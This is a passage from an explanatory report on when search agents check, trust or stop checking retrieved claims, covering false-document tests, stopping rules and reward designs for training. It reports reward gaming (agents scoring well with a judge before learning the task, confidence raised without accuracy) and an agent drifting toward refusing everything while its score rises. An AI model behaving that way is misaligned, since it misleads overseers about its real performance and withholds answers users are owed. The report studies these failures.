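The false document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that did well without it. Qwen3-32B solved too few tasks to show much. The problem wasn't specific to one agent program, because GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell from 70% to 22% in another, MiroFlow. When the researchers replaced the search tool with simple keyword matching, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks without the false document, and it adopted the false answer on all 23 once the document was added.

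In one run, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the false document and 12 with it, and its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. With the false document, it still retrieved at least one true record in every task, but it retrieved a complete chain of records in only 16 tasks, down from 45.

### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent may give the false answer because it never found evidence against it, or because it found the evidence and didn't use it. *DRNOISE* separates the two with a formula:

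chance of the false answer = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

Here r is the chance that the agent finds a refutation before it stops. The chance that it gives the false answer is δ₀ if it hasn't found a refutation and δ₁ if it has. Longer searches can raise r, but they don't change δ₁.

A small tendency to stop early can keep r low. Suppose an agent needs four more records to refute a claim, each search finds one of them, and the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each search. It will find all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If each search has a 50% chance of finding the next record, that falls to about 20%, even with no limit on searches.

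The researchers read three failed runs in detail. In one, GPT-5.4 stopped after two searches, before it had seen anything that ruled out the false answer. In another, it needed a branch office whose battery would be online in June, and it chose one even though a record it had retrieved listed that office's battery as under maintenance. In the third, it needed a supplier with no late deliveries and chose Rook Machining, even though it had twice retrieved a record of a Rook delivery that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. It ran nine searches in that run, compared with five when it solved the same task without the false document. The researchers picked these runs to illustrate different failures, so the runs don't show how common each failure is.

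Judging from the totals, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer in at least 10 of the 16 tasks in which it retrieved both a complete chain of records and the false document. When it instead had all the records and the false document in its prompt and didn't need to search, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly and gave the false answer in only 8. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, but GPT-5.4 seems much better at comparing records when it sees them together than when it finds them over several searches. An agent might therefore do better if it collected its evidence on an important claim and reread it all at once before answering.

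Making the truth easier to find also helped, though less. Replacing one chain of records with a report that stated the right answer directly raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 63, but the model still gave the false answer on 36% of the tasks it had solved without the false document.

GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer about as often from a trade magazine as from an official audit report (84% and 83% of the tasks it had solved), but less often from an anonymous forum post (54%). The post also expressed some doubt, so the model may have been reacting to the wording rather than to the forum, as several models did in LaunderBench. In the MisKnow-Agent tests, by contrast, more authoritative publishers persuaded agents more often.

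### Telling the agent to verify

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent to check its answer. *DRNOISE* tried three instructions on GPT-5.4.

| Instruction | Right answers out of 100 | Adopted the false answer on tasks it had solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84% |
| Verify the answer against the evidence and keep searching to confirm it | 28 | 69% |
| Check any answer stated in a summary against the records, and trust the records if they conflict | 67 | 20% |
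| Retrieve and cite at least two records before answering, and trust the records over any summary | 64 | 21% |

The general instruction helped a little. The two specific ones helped a lot, but they described the trap, and an agent on the open web doesn't know in advance which trap it will face. The added documents in this experiment were also always false, so an agent that ignored every summary would have lost nothing. Real summaries are often right when a record is out of date. If a hospital's stock list doesn't yet show last week's recall, an agent that always trusts the record over the news report will tell a ward to keep using a faulty pump.

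A better general instruction might ask the agent to name a record that would contradict the claim, then look for it. For the supplier question, that would be a record of a late delivery. This follows from the formula, since the agent often needs only one record to refute a false answer but many to establish the right one. Nobody seems to have tested this wording on the same tasks.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

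Some questions have no answer to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones concern the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital. The right response is to abstain, which here includes pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

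The researchers tested nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. One reason is that people write mostly about what they know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the relevant documents suggested this, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer.

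Xie and colleagues also measured the resources a model used per correct response. They added the tokens it wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read, and 500 for each search, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. The table shows what happened as they let one model, o4-mini, search more.

| Maximum searches | Correct responses, all questions | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|
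| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

In this table, o4-mini's overall score stopped improving after three searches, while its spending kept rising. The score covers both answerable and unanswerable questions. Extra searches raised accuracy on answerable questions for a while but steadily reduced abstention on unanswerable ones. A developer whose users rarely ask unanswerable questions could therefore reasonably allow more than three searches.

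To estimate the waste directly, the researchers took questions that a model had got right, cut its searches short, and made it answer from what it had found so far. Six models used an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, so they searched about 70% more than necessary. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the calculation counts lucky guesses as correct answers and a model can't know at the time that its current answer is right. The excess was also only about a quarter of a search per question.

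Telling six models in the prompt that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50% to 60% on average, and showing them examples of abstention raised it to 63%. Each change lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

A retrieved claim is like an unanswerable question if no available source can settle it, such as a prediction that the pump will still be on sale in 2035. The agent can avoid many useless searches by first asking what kind of document could confirm the claim and whether anyone could have written it yet.

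### Searching a source that has failed

In other cases the answer exists, but the agent's source has stopped returning anything useful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. Each question needed two facts from a set of ten paragraphs, and the agent had eight actions to search, read further or answer. In some runs every search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. In others the source failed only at first, failed only later, or worked throughout, so an agent that always gave up or always persisted would be wrong in some runs.

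After each result, the researchers asked the agent in a copy of the conversation whether that result was useful, while the original run continued without the question. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions, which counted as a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered one of them on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer after those five results, it got 114 right from memory.

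An agent may stop for reasons other than the evidence. One that always answers at its sixth action will answer more often after five useless results than after two, because more time has passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step. For example, an agent might have seen four results in each of two runs. In the first run, it judged all four useless. In the second, it judged the second result useful and the last two useless. If useless results make the agent stop, it should be more likely to answer in the first run.

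The researchers subtract the rate of answering in the second kind of case from the rate in the first. The difference should be about zero for an agent that follows a clock or a deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results have piled up. A negative difference means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful earlier, which can be sensible. A separate analysis that tried to remove this effect found that each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points in the three smaller open models, whereas a good stopping rule would have raised it.

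The table averages the success rates of four open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, over the six patterns of failure.

| What the researchers changed | Same-step difference, lowest to highest model | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 to −0.02 | 35% |
| Prompt allows answers from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 36% |
| Prompt states the stopping rule | −0.31 to +0.09 | 36% |
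| Prompt states the number of actions left | −0.20 to 0.00 | 42% |
| Prompt states the actions left and a price per search | −0.19 to +0.09 | 42% |
| Software enforces the stopping rule | +0.33 to +0.37 | 40% |
| Software enforces the rule, prompt states the actions left | +0.19 to +0.27 | 44% |

Telling the four models in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row hardly changed how often they succeeded, and only two of them followed the rule even partly. Showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop at five either.

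Telling the models how many actions were left raised success by more, on average, than the enforced rule did. It worked because the models then answered before they ran out of actions, with the three smaller ones mostly waiting until the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16 actions, these three waited until the sixteenth to answer, used about twice as many searches on a failing source, and got no more questions right. A developer who looks only at success could therefore mistake an agent that answers because of the deadline for one that can judge when to stop checking.

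Bigger models did somewhat better. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decisions to stop partly on the evidence without help, and it still used up its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. A reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop too readily. It answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, but also on 47% of questions where the source would have recovered after two failures. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol only labeled data, so it is unclear how the newest models behave as agents here.

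### Enforcing the rule in software

When the program that runs the agent enforces the rule, it works like this.

1. After each result, the program gets the agent's judgment of whether the result was useful.
2. If the agent says "useless", the program adds one to a count. Any other reply sets the count back to zero.
3. When the count reaches five, the program removes the search tool for that turn and tells the agent to answer.

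The large same-step difference in the table is automatic, since the program does the stopping. More informatively, success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for all four open models and for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule also did slightly better than a version that counted random "useless" signals at the same overall rate, so the agent's judgments helped somewhat. Doubling the limit did not change where most of the models stopped.

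Asking the agent for judgments takes three to five extra model calls per question. The program can avoid these calls by searching the agent's reasoning for phrases that describe a result as useless. This worked about as well as asking for three of the four open models, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, whose reasoning rarely included an assessment of the result. Counting the words that the result shared with the question also worked about as well as the agent's judgment, but this might not hold for real failures, where a useless page is often on the right topic.

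The stopping rule has to fit the source. A threshold of five worked best when sources recovered after at most three failures. When Zhang and colleagues made the source recover after exactly five failures, the rule ended the search just before the useful results arrived, which lowered success by about 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B.

These agents had to answer, so the program made them guess from memory when their search ended. An agent verifying a claim, such as a pump's flow rate, should end its search in the same way but then report that it couldn't confirm the figure, or try another source.

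One can estimate a threshold for stopping from a few numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a source can settle a claim. If it can, each search still fails 40% of the time, and if it can't, every search fails. By Bayes' rule, each failed search lowers the chance that the source can settle the claim.

| Useless results in a row | Chance that the source can settle the claim | Chance that the next search settles it |
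|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 48% |
| 1 | 62% | 37% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 9% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 4% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 2% | 1.0% |

If settling the claim is worth five times the effort of a search, the agent should continue as long as the next search has more than a 20% chance of success, which means stopping after three failed searches. If it is worth fifty times the effort, the agent should stop after six. Raising the value tenfold only doubles the number of searches because the chance of success falls quickly with each failure. These figures assume that each search tries something new, so an agent that repeats its query should stop sooner.

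As in Wald's test, the results so far determine whether the agent keeps checking. The agent doesn't need to do the arithmetic each time, because a developer can work out one limit for ordinary claims and a higher one for high-stakes claims, then have the program do the counting.

The experiments suggest that the model should judge each page and the program should decide when to stop. Models can usually tell whether a page helped, but they are poor at turning a series of such judgments into a decision to stop, which the program can do reliably. The program is also better placed to enforce rules that require more checking. In the *DRNOISE* test, the third instruction was that GPT-5.4 "must" cite two records, but no program confirmed that it had, and the instruction worked no better than the milder advice. A program could reject an answer about a drug dose until the agent has opened the label,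 though the agent would still have to read the label correctly.

### Using confidence to decide

A fixed limit can end a hopeless search, but it doesn't show the agent when it has found enough. An early system called FIRE used the model's confidence to decide when to stop. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's steps as follows:

1. The model reads the claim and any evidence collected so far. If it is confident, it gives a verdict, and otherwise it writes a search query.
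2. The program runs the query, adds the results to the evidence and returns to the first step.
3. If the last two queries or sets of results are nearly identical, or the model reaches a fixed limit, the program ends the search and the model has to give a verdict.

Systems before FIRE searched a fixed number of times for each claim. Checking 559 claims with GPT-4o-mini cost $0.34 with FIRE and $3.36 with SAFE, one of those earlier systems, and the two were about equally accurate. On another set of claims, having the program stop the search after two similar queries cut search costs by a third without lowering accuracy. Asking the model to write more varied queries didn't help, so a check by the program again worked better than an instruction to the model.

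The researchers worried that models would be too confident to search, so they tried requiring at least one search for every claim. This nearly doubled the cost of searching and brought no overall gain. Requiring two searches made accuracy slightly worse. They concluded that most of the claims were simple enough to judge without much searching.

That conclusion depends heavily on which claims are being checked. When the researchers removed the search tool, GPT-4o-mini's score for spotting false claims, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.59 to 0.49 on one dataset, from 0.53 to 0.48 on a second and from 0.70 to 0.63 on a third. The claims were mostly about facts the model had already learned in training. A model that stops checking when it is confident may never search for last month's pump recall, as ChatGPT's denial of the capture of Maduro suggests.

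Confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. GPT-4o-mini judged most claims in one dataset without searching when it could write out its reasoning first. When it had to decide without writing any reasoning, it searched at least once for most claims in the same dataset. If an agent stops checking based on its confidence, the stopping point therefore depends partly on how the developer set up the prompt.

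### Adding the expected gain from another search

SEAC, Dong and colleagues' system from *Stop or Clarify?*, weighs both the expected gain from another search and the risk of stopping. It works in five steps.

1. SEAC retrieves evidence, and a small model trained for fact-checking gives a provisional verdict.
2. It calculates the risk of stopping, u, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk is higher when the model is unsure, the evidence covers little of the claim or the passages conflict.
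3. It finds the 20 most similar earlier cases in which it searched again and averages how much those searches helped. This is the expected gain, g.
4. It calculates u + g − c, where the cost c is 0.1, and searches again if the total is above 0.56 and it has searches left.
5. After a further search, it records how much the risk fell and the evidence improved, minus the cost, for use with later claims.

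SEAC has no access to the correct answers while it runs, so the recorded gain measures whether the evidence looks better, not whether the verdict is right. If u is 0.5 and g is 0.2, the total is 0.6 and SEAC searches again. If u is still 0.5 but g is 0.1, the total is 0.5 and SEAC stops.

The table gives its accuracy on 300 scientific claims (SciFact), 2,297 political statements (LIAR) and 19,998 claims based on Wikipedia (FEVER).

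| Dataset | SEAC | Best rival system | Extra searches per claim | Most extra searches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 71.3% | 66.7% | 1.00 | 2 |
| LIAR | 65.4% | 63.3% | 1.00 | 1 |
| FEVER | 64.0% | 60.9% | 0.64 | 1 |

The gains on LIAR and FEVER were statistically significant, but the gain on SciFact wasn't. The more serious problem is that SEAC hardly chose when to stop on LIAR and SciFact. It used its one extra search on every LIAR claim and exactly one per claim on SciFact, the same number as a fixed rule of always searching once more. Only FEVER tests whether SEAC can identify which claims need another search.

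The experiments that removed parts of SEAC are inconclusive. On SciFact, two versions made no extra searches, but the one that ignored the model's uncertainty scored 71.0% and the other scored only 34.0%. SEAC has other steps that can change a verdict without a search, and these evidently had a large effect. A cleaner test matched each claim with the wrong past cases and kept everything else fixed. Accuracy on SciFact fell to 68.5%, so past experience seems to help a little.

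SEAC's score is also flawed because it adds the whole risk, as if a search could remove all of it. Suppose u is 0.9 and similar searches in the past changed nothing. SEAC will have recorded a gain of −0.1 for them, because it subtracts the cost. The total is then 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so SEAC searches again even though similar searches have not helped. The formula for the value of a check avoids this by counting only the part of the expected loss that the check would remove. SEAC also subtracts the cost twice, but that has the same effect as a higher threshold.

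The two errors account for similar shares of SEAC's wrong verdicts. Dong and colleagues attribute 22% to 35% of these verdicts to stopping too early, depending on the dataset, and 20% to 28% to extra searches that didn't help. A higher threshold would reduce one error and increase the other. To reduce both, SEAC would need a better estimate of which searches will succeed.

### When the evidence is already there

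A better stopping rule can't help if the agent has the evidence but misjudges it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims from search to verdict. They used one small model (Qwen 3.5, nine billion parameters) and compared a single search with several ways of deciding whether to search again.

| Method | Accuracy on FEVER, FEVER 2.0, AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
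|---|---|---|
| One search, then a verdict | 81%, 74%, 65% | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Model decides whether the evidence is enough | 81%, 69%, 65% | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Model lists questions and searches for each | 81%, 70%, 64% | 4.4 to 4.6 |
| Each answer goes into the next query | 67%, 52%, 45% | 7.9 to 9.8 |
| Agent chooses its own searches | 80%, 67%, 65% | 4.3 to 7.2 |

The researchers first gave the system tiny collections that held little beyond the evidence it needed, to see which errors remained once the search was easy. As they expected with such small collections, none of the more elaborate methods did better than a single search, which found everything for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence.

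With a single search, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted. It had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of these 33. It gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but the program changed the verdict to "not enough information" because its reply failed one of several consistency rules. One rule allows a verdict of "supported" only if the model has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim.

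Enforced rules can be too strict. On AVeriTeC, a set of real claims from the web, they lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, below the 66% that a program would score by always answering "refuted". Developers should therefore test these rules on claims with known answers and count how many correct verdicts they overturn. The rule for leaving a failed source passed this kind of test, at least for sources that recovered quickly.

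The researchers then repeated the experiment with full collections, including about 21 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the methods that searched further made up the loss. In one repeat, letting the model decide whether it had enough evidence raised accuracy by one to four points. This gain is hard to distinguish from chance, because the model sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests. No stopping rule could have recovered part of the loss on AVeriTeC, because the collection had all the cited pages for only 39 of the 99 claims whose original fact-checks cited web pages.

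Pavlíček and colleagues found that judgment was the weak point, but they tested one small model and had already used the 293 claims to develop their system. Their finding may not hold for stronger models. In the *DRNOISE* tests, GPT-5.4 had more trouble finding evidence than judging it. It answered 91 tasks correctly with all the evidence in its prompt but only 12 when it had to search.

A developer can find out which problem an agent has by running the same comparison on a few hundred claims with known answers. If the agent still makes most of its mistakes when given all the evidence, changing when it stops won't help much. If most of the mistakes disappear, the developer can look at how the failed searches ended. If they ended at the first plausible answer, the developer can add a rule that requires more evidence. If they ran to the limit without finding anything, the developer can add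 a rule that ends them sooner.

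## Training an agent to allocate its checks

Developers can write rules for when an agent checks a claim and when it stops, or train the agent to decide for itself. Most search agents now learn through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question several times, choosing its own searches. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. What the agent learns about checking therefore depends on what the program scores and which documents it can find during training.

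### Outcome rewards

Agents are usually trained with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Search-R1, a 2025 training recipe that many later systems build on, gives 1 for an answer that matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. An agent that is 5% sure of an answer scores 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so under this reward it should always guess.

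The documents an agent searches during training also affect whether it learns to check claims. Search-R1 and many of its successors train on Wikipedia, where the first passage that states an answer is usually right. An agent that looks for a second source normally gets the same answer and the same reward, so training does not encourage the extra check.

An agent trained with an outcome reward searches too much on ordinary questions. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked one such agent during training. By step 50 it almost never answered without searching, and eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. The reward doesn't penalize searches, and a search sometimes helps, so the agent searches by default. It doesn't learn to adjust its searching to the quality of what it has found.

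### An audit with copied claims

Yang and colleagues, who ran the EchoSpec tests described earlier, tested how these agents behave when the collection contains echoes. They used 1,114 questions that each need facts from more than one article. The agents could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times, and each search returned three passages. The researchers then added short passages that stated a false answer and left the primary source in place.

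A single copy overturned 29% to 48% of the answers that agents got right without it. Eight paraphrased copies overturned 58% to 73%, across five base models and seven released agents trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models did no better. With eight copies, a 32-billion-parameter model deferred 63% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter model deferred 61% of the time.

Outcome rewards raised deference by only a few points but sharply reduced abstention. In one test, Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence, so that the right response was to abstain. A seven-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of these questions before training and on 3% to 14% after 100 training steps. Before training, the models abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so training mostly removed a general reluctance to answer.

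Much of the harm from the copies came from crowding out the primary source. Agents retrieved the source in 53% to 72% of attempts when the collection held one copy, but in only 20% to 31% when it held eight. With eight copies, agents deferred to the copies 25% to 34% of the time when they retrieved the source and 70% to 85% of the time when they didn't. Search-R1 also stopped sooner, after about 1.9 searches instead of 2.5, whether the copies were true or false.

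Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents weigh evidence well once they have it. That may overrate the agents, since the questions on which they find the source may be the easier ones. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches, it found the source more than twice as often, but its deference fell only from 69% to 56%.

One of their examples, from ordinary unforced searching, suggests why more searches may not help. The question asked who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile. The right answer was Phil Hanseroth, but the copies named his twin, Tim. Search-R1 then looked for support for the answer it already had by searching for "Tim Hanseroth". It found that he does write songs for Carlile and gave his name.

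### Altered collections and demonstrations

In response, Yang and colleagues built EchoSpec, a training method that changes both the documents and the reward. It pairs each question with the original document collection and with altered ones, and the developer knows the right response in each case.

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | The original answer |
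| Add copies of a false claim | The original answer |
| Add copies of the true claim | The original answer |
| Edit the primary passage to state a different answer | The new answer |
| Remove the passages that give the answer | Abstain |

Each change keeps the agent from learning a shortcut. If every repeated claim in training were false, the agent could learn to reject whatever it saw repeated. Training therefore includes copies of both true and false claims, with the same wording apart from the answer, so the agent can't tell them apart by style or number. The edited passages stop it from relying on memory. Other pages may still contain a removed answer, so a program searches for it for up to four rounds and discards the question if the answer still appears.

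Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that an agent sometimes shows, and untrained agents rarely search past the copies, so EchoSpec starts with demonstrations. A larger model gets a note naming the articles that lead to the answer, then searches until it has confirmed the answer or run out of searches. A program keeps only the attempts that meet three conditions.

1. It ends correctly, either with the primary passage in hand or with an abstention after at least three searches.
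2. The larger model searched for an article from the note only if the question or an earlier passage had mentioned it.
3. The reasoning never mentions the note.

The second condition matters because the smaller model will have no note, so it has to learn a route it could have found without one. Yang and colleagues kept 3,582 demonstrations, removed the note from each, and trained the smaller model to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning.

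### The price of a wrong answer

In the second stage, the agent gets a reward of 1 for a right answer if it has retrieved the primary passage, and 0.25 if it hasn't. It also gets 1 for abstaining when the evidence is gone, but 0 for abstaining on a question that has an answer. For a wrong answer, it loses λ, which Yang and colleagues set at 0.1.

Suppose the agent has the primary passage and its answer has probability p of being right. Abstaining earns 0. Answering earns, on average,

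p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering is better when this is above zero, which means

p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.1, the agent should answer whenever it is more than 9% sure, but with λ = 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. An agent that is 50% sure would gain 0.45 on average by answering when λ = 0.1 and lose 4 when λ = 9. With λ = 0, the threshold is zero, so the agent always guesses, as it does under an outcome reward.

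This is the earlier rule for using or dropping a claim, with λ in place of L/G, where L is the loss from using a false claim and G is the loss from dropping a true one. In the earlier case, L = 100 and G = 10, so λ = 10. EchoSpec's λ of 0.1 would suit a case where using a false claim does a tenth as much harm as dropping a true one, which might be so for a pub quiz answer but not for a drug dose.

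EchoSpec also gives the agent a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the primary passage and up to 0.15 for the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it doesn't change the threshold.

### How normalisation cancels the penalty

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can undo all of this. For a group of attempts at the same question, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. Suppose an agent attempts a question six times, abstaining twice and answering incorrectly four times.

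| Step | λ = 0.1, abstained / wrong | λ = 9, abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 / −0.1 | 0 / −9 |
| Subtract the average | +0.067 / −0.033 | +6 / −3 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | +1.41 / −0.71 | +1.41 / −0.71 |

The standard deviation is proportional to λ, so dividing by it cancels λ. A mild penalty then pushes the agent toward abstention as hard as a severe one. When Yang and colleagues trained with this division and λ = 0.1, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of questions that had answers. They removed the division and kept only the subtraction.

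*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that λ can stop affecting what an agent learns once the agent abstains most of the time. If five of six attempts abstain and the sixth answers, normalisation gives the sixth +2.24 when it is right and −2.24 when it is wrong, at any λ. Because right and wrong answers then count equally, the agent learns to answer when it is more than 50% sure, which is far too cautious for λ = 0.1 and far too bold for λ = 9.

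They also found that an agent can drift toward refusing everything while its training score goes up. If answering every question loses points on average, refusing them all raises the score to zero, so a developer who watches only the score would think the agent was improving.

### What EchoSpec achieved

The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The outcome-reward version has a slightly lower abstention rate here than in the audit because it comes from a different run.

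| Version | Deference, eight copies | Accuracy, eight copies | Abstention, evidence deleted | Share of answers right, standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 5.5% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| Outcome reward | 67.7% | 8.1% | 1.4% | 37.2% |
| Penalty for wrong answers, no demonstrations | 69.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% | 42.4% |
| Demonstrations only | 47.2% | 13.9% | 33.1% | 47.0% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
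| EchoSpec with λ = 0 | 29.3% | 19.5% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

EchoSpec roughly halved deference. In one test question, the agent had to find when the architect William Flannery's employer went into publishing. Eight copies gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 read three of them and answered 1890. The EchoSpec agent learned from another passage that the employer was William Randolph Hearst, searched for Hearst, and found the correct year, 1887.

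With no penalty (last row), deference was about the same but the agent abstained much less, so the agent didn't learn to look for the source from the penalty. It evidently learned that from the demonstrations and the altered collections, and the penalty trained it when to give up. Raising λ alone would make the agent refuse more often without making it check more.

The demonstrations also have to come from a capable teacher. When the seven-billion-parameter model produced its own demonstrations with the help of the note, deference was still 51.5% after the full training.

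The agent remained unreliable. It answered only 27.3% of questions correctly with no copies present, and 16.7% with eight. Deference counts only the questions an agent answers correctly without copies, so an agent can have low deference and still get most questions wrong. The agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence, but also on 27.8% of those with the evidence intact, so it still wasn't good at telling the two apart.

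The method also worked less well on unfamiliar writing. Qwen3-32B wrote the false claims used in training. Deference to eight copies was 19.0% when Qwen3-32B also wrote the test claims and 38.8% when a different model, Phi-4, wrote them. This is worrying for the open web, where the agent will encounter many more writing styles.

To use this method, a developer must know the primary source for every training question. That is feasible for questions built from Wikipedia articles, but much harder for a claim such as "this pump sounds fewer alarms than its rival".

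### Charges for searching

A developer who worries more about wasted searches can penalize the agent for each search. Tang and colleagues first tried a flat penalty, but the agent learned to avoid searches it needed, and its training collapsed at around step 250. Not searching is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, and the agent can discover this long before it learns which searches are useful.

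SAAS, the paper's own method, penalizes the agent only for searches that seem unnecessary. For each question, the agent makes some attempts with the search tool and some without it.

- If at least two attempts without search are right, SAAS charges for every search.
- If none of those is right but some attempts with search are, it charges only for searches beyond the fewest that any right attempt used.
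- In other cases it charges nothing.

The penalty applies only when the final answer is right, so the agent gains nothing from a quick wrong answer. It also starts only after the agent has learned to search, because applying it from the start lowered a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. The seven-billion-parameter version reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, the most accurate rival, reached 49.8% with 2.19 searches.

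For an agent that has to check claims, though, SAAS could be harmful. If one attempt reads a single data sheet and gives the right flow rate, SAAS treats one search as sufficient and penalizes another attempt for confirming the rate with a testing laboratory. The second search is redundant when the data is clean, but it may be needed to reach the right answer when the collection contains eight copies of a false claim.

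The first rule has a similar problem with facts that change. An agent that correctly remembers who ran a hospital when its training questions were written will learn not to look that up, and will still not look it up after someone else takes over. A developer could reduce both problems by applying SAAS's penalties in EchoSpec's altered collections, where an attempt that stops at the first page often fails.

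*ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose a fact-checking system's next search, for example on Wikipedia, on fact-checking sites or for counter-evidence. The penalty for each search is so small that the network may learn to search too much. Each search subtracts 0.01 from the network's reward. Each new item of evidence adds up to 0.05, for at most four items, and a rise in the system's estimate of its own reliability adds more. A search that finds one item and changes nothing else can therefore still raise the reward by 0.04.

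That reward never depends on whether the verdict is right. The reliability estimate comes from another network trained on a language model's ratings, so the search network could get more reward by finding pages that raise the system's confidence without making its verdict more accurate. Echoes could have this effect unless the system recognised them as republished, which it tries to do. The system is also rewarded for any change in its verdict in either direction, so it could gain by finding one page for a claim and then one against it, though a limit of five searches per claim keeps the waste small.

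ToE as a whole did well in small tests. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, it correctly classified 64% of a set of deliberately deceptive claims, compared with 16% for DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. But every claim in that set was false, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the trained search network with an untrained one. Removing the option to search for counter-evidence lowered accuracy from 80% to 63% on a separate set of only 30 claims.

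### Rewards for using the evidence

Other designs reward what the agent does with a page after finding it. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes VERITAS, which gives small bonuses when the agent's reasoning uses the passage it has just retrieved and when its answer follows from that reasoning. A judge model scores the first of these. A right answer earns 1, and the bonuses have weights of 0.05 and 0.02.

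Training with the bonus for using retrieved passages raised the average score the judge gave from 61% to 70%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. When Zhou and colleagues applied the bonus from the start of training, the score rose to 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%, because the agent had learned to get high scores from the judge before it had learned to find answers. They now phase the bonus in after the agent has been through the training questions once.

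They also describe an agent that learned to write out its reasoning steps but often didn't make proper use of what it retrieved. The agent is a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for writing its steps in the required format. On one set of questions, its accuracy was almost the same as the original's (43.6% compared with 43.3%), which hid a large difference in reasoning. It made proper use of the retrieved text only 24% of the time, compared with 56% for the original. It often went straight from a page to the next query without considering what it had read, and it tended to continue until it ran out of searches.

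*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write down what it remembers about each query in a separate prompt that contains nothing else, so that retrieved text can't influence its memory. The agent then sees its memory and the retrieved passages side by side and must declare which one it relies on. It earns a reward if its answer matches the source it declares.

In a test with three-billion-parameter models, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the agents' reasoning was based on facts in the text they had been given. SOAR failed this test about 4% of the time and Search-R1 failed it 16% of the time. SOAR was also more accurate on average, at 41.4% compared with 37.2% for Search-R1.

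Both methods reward an answer for matching a text, and whether it matches is the easiest of the three questions from the start of the pump memo. An agent satisfies VERITAS if it reasons carefully from a false data sheet, and it satisfies SOAR if it copies the flow rate from that sheet and declares the sheet as its source. The reward for a right answer would correct this only if false pages were common in training. An agent trained with SOAR could also pick an answer first and then declare any source that contains it.

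### Rewards for abstaining

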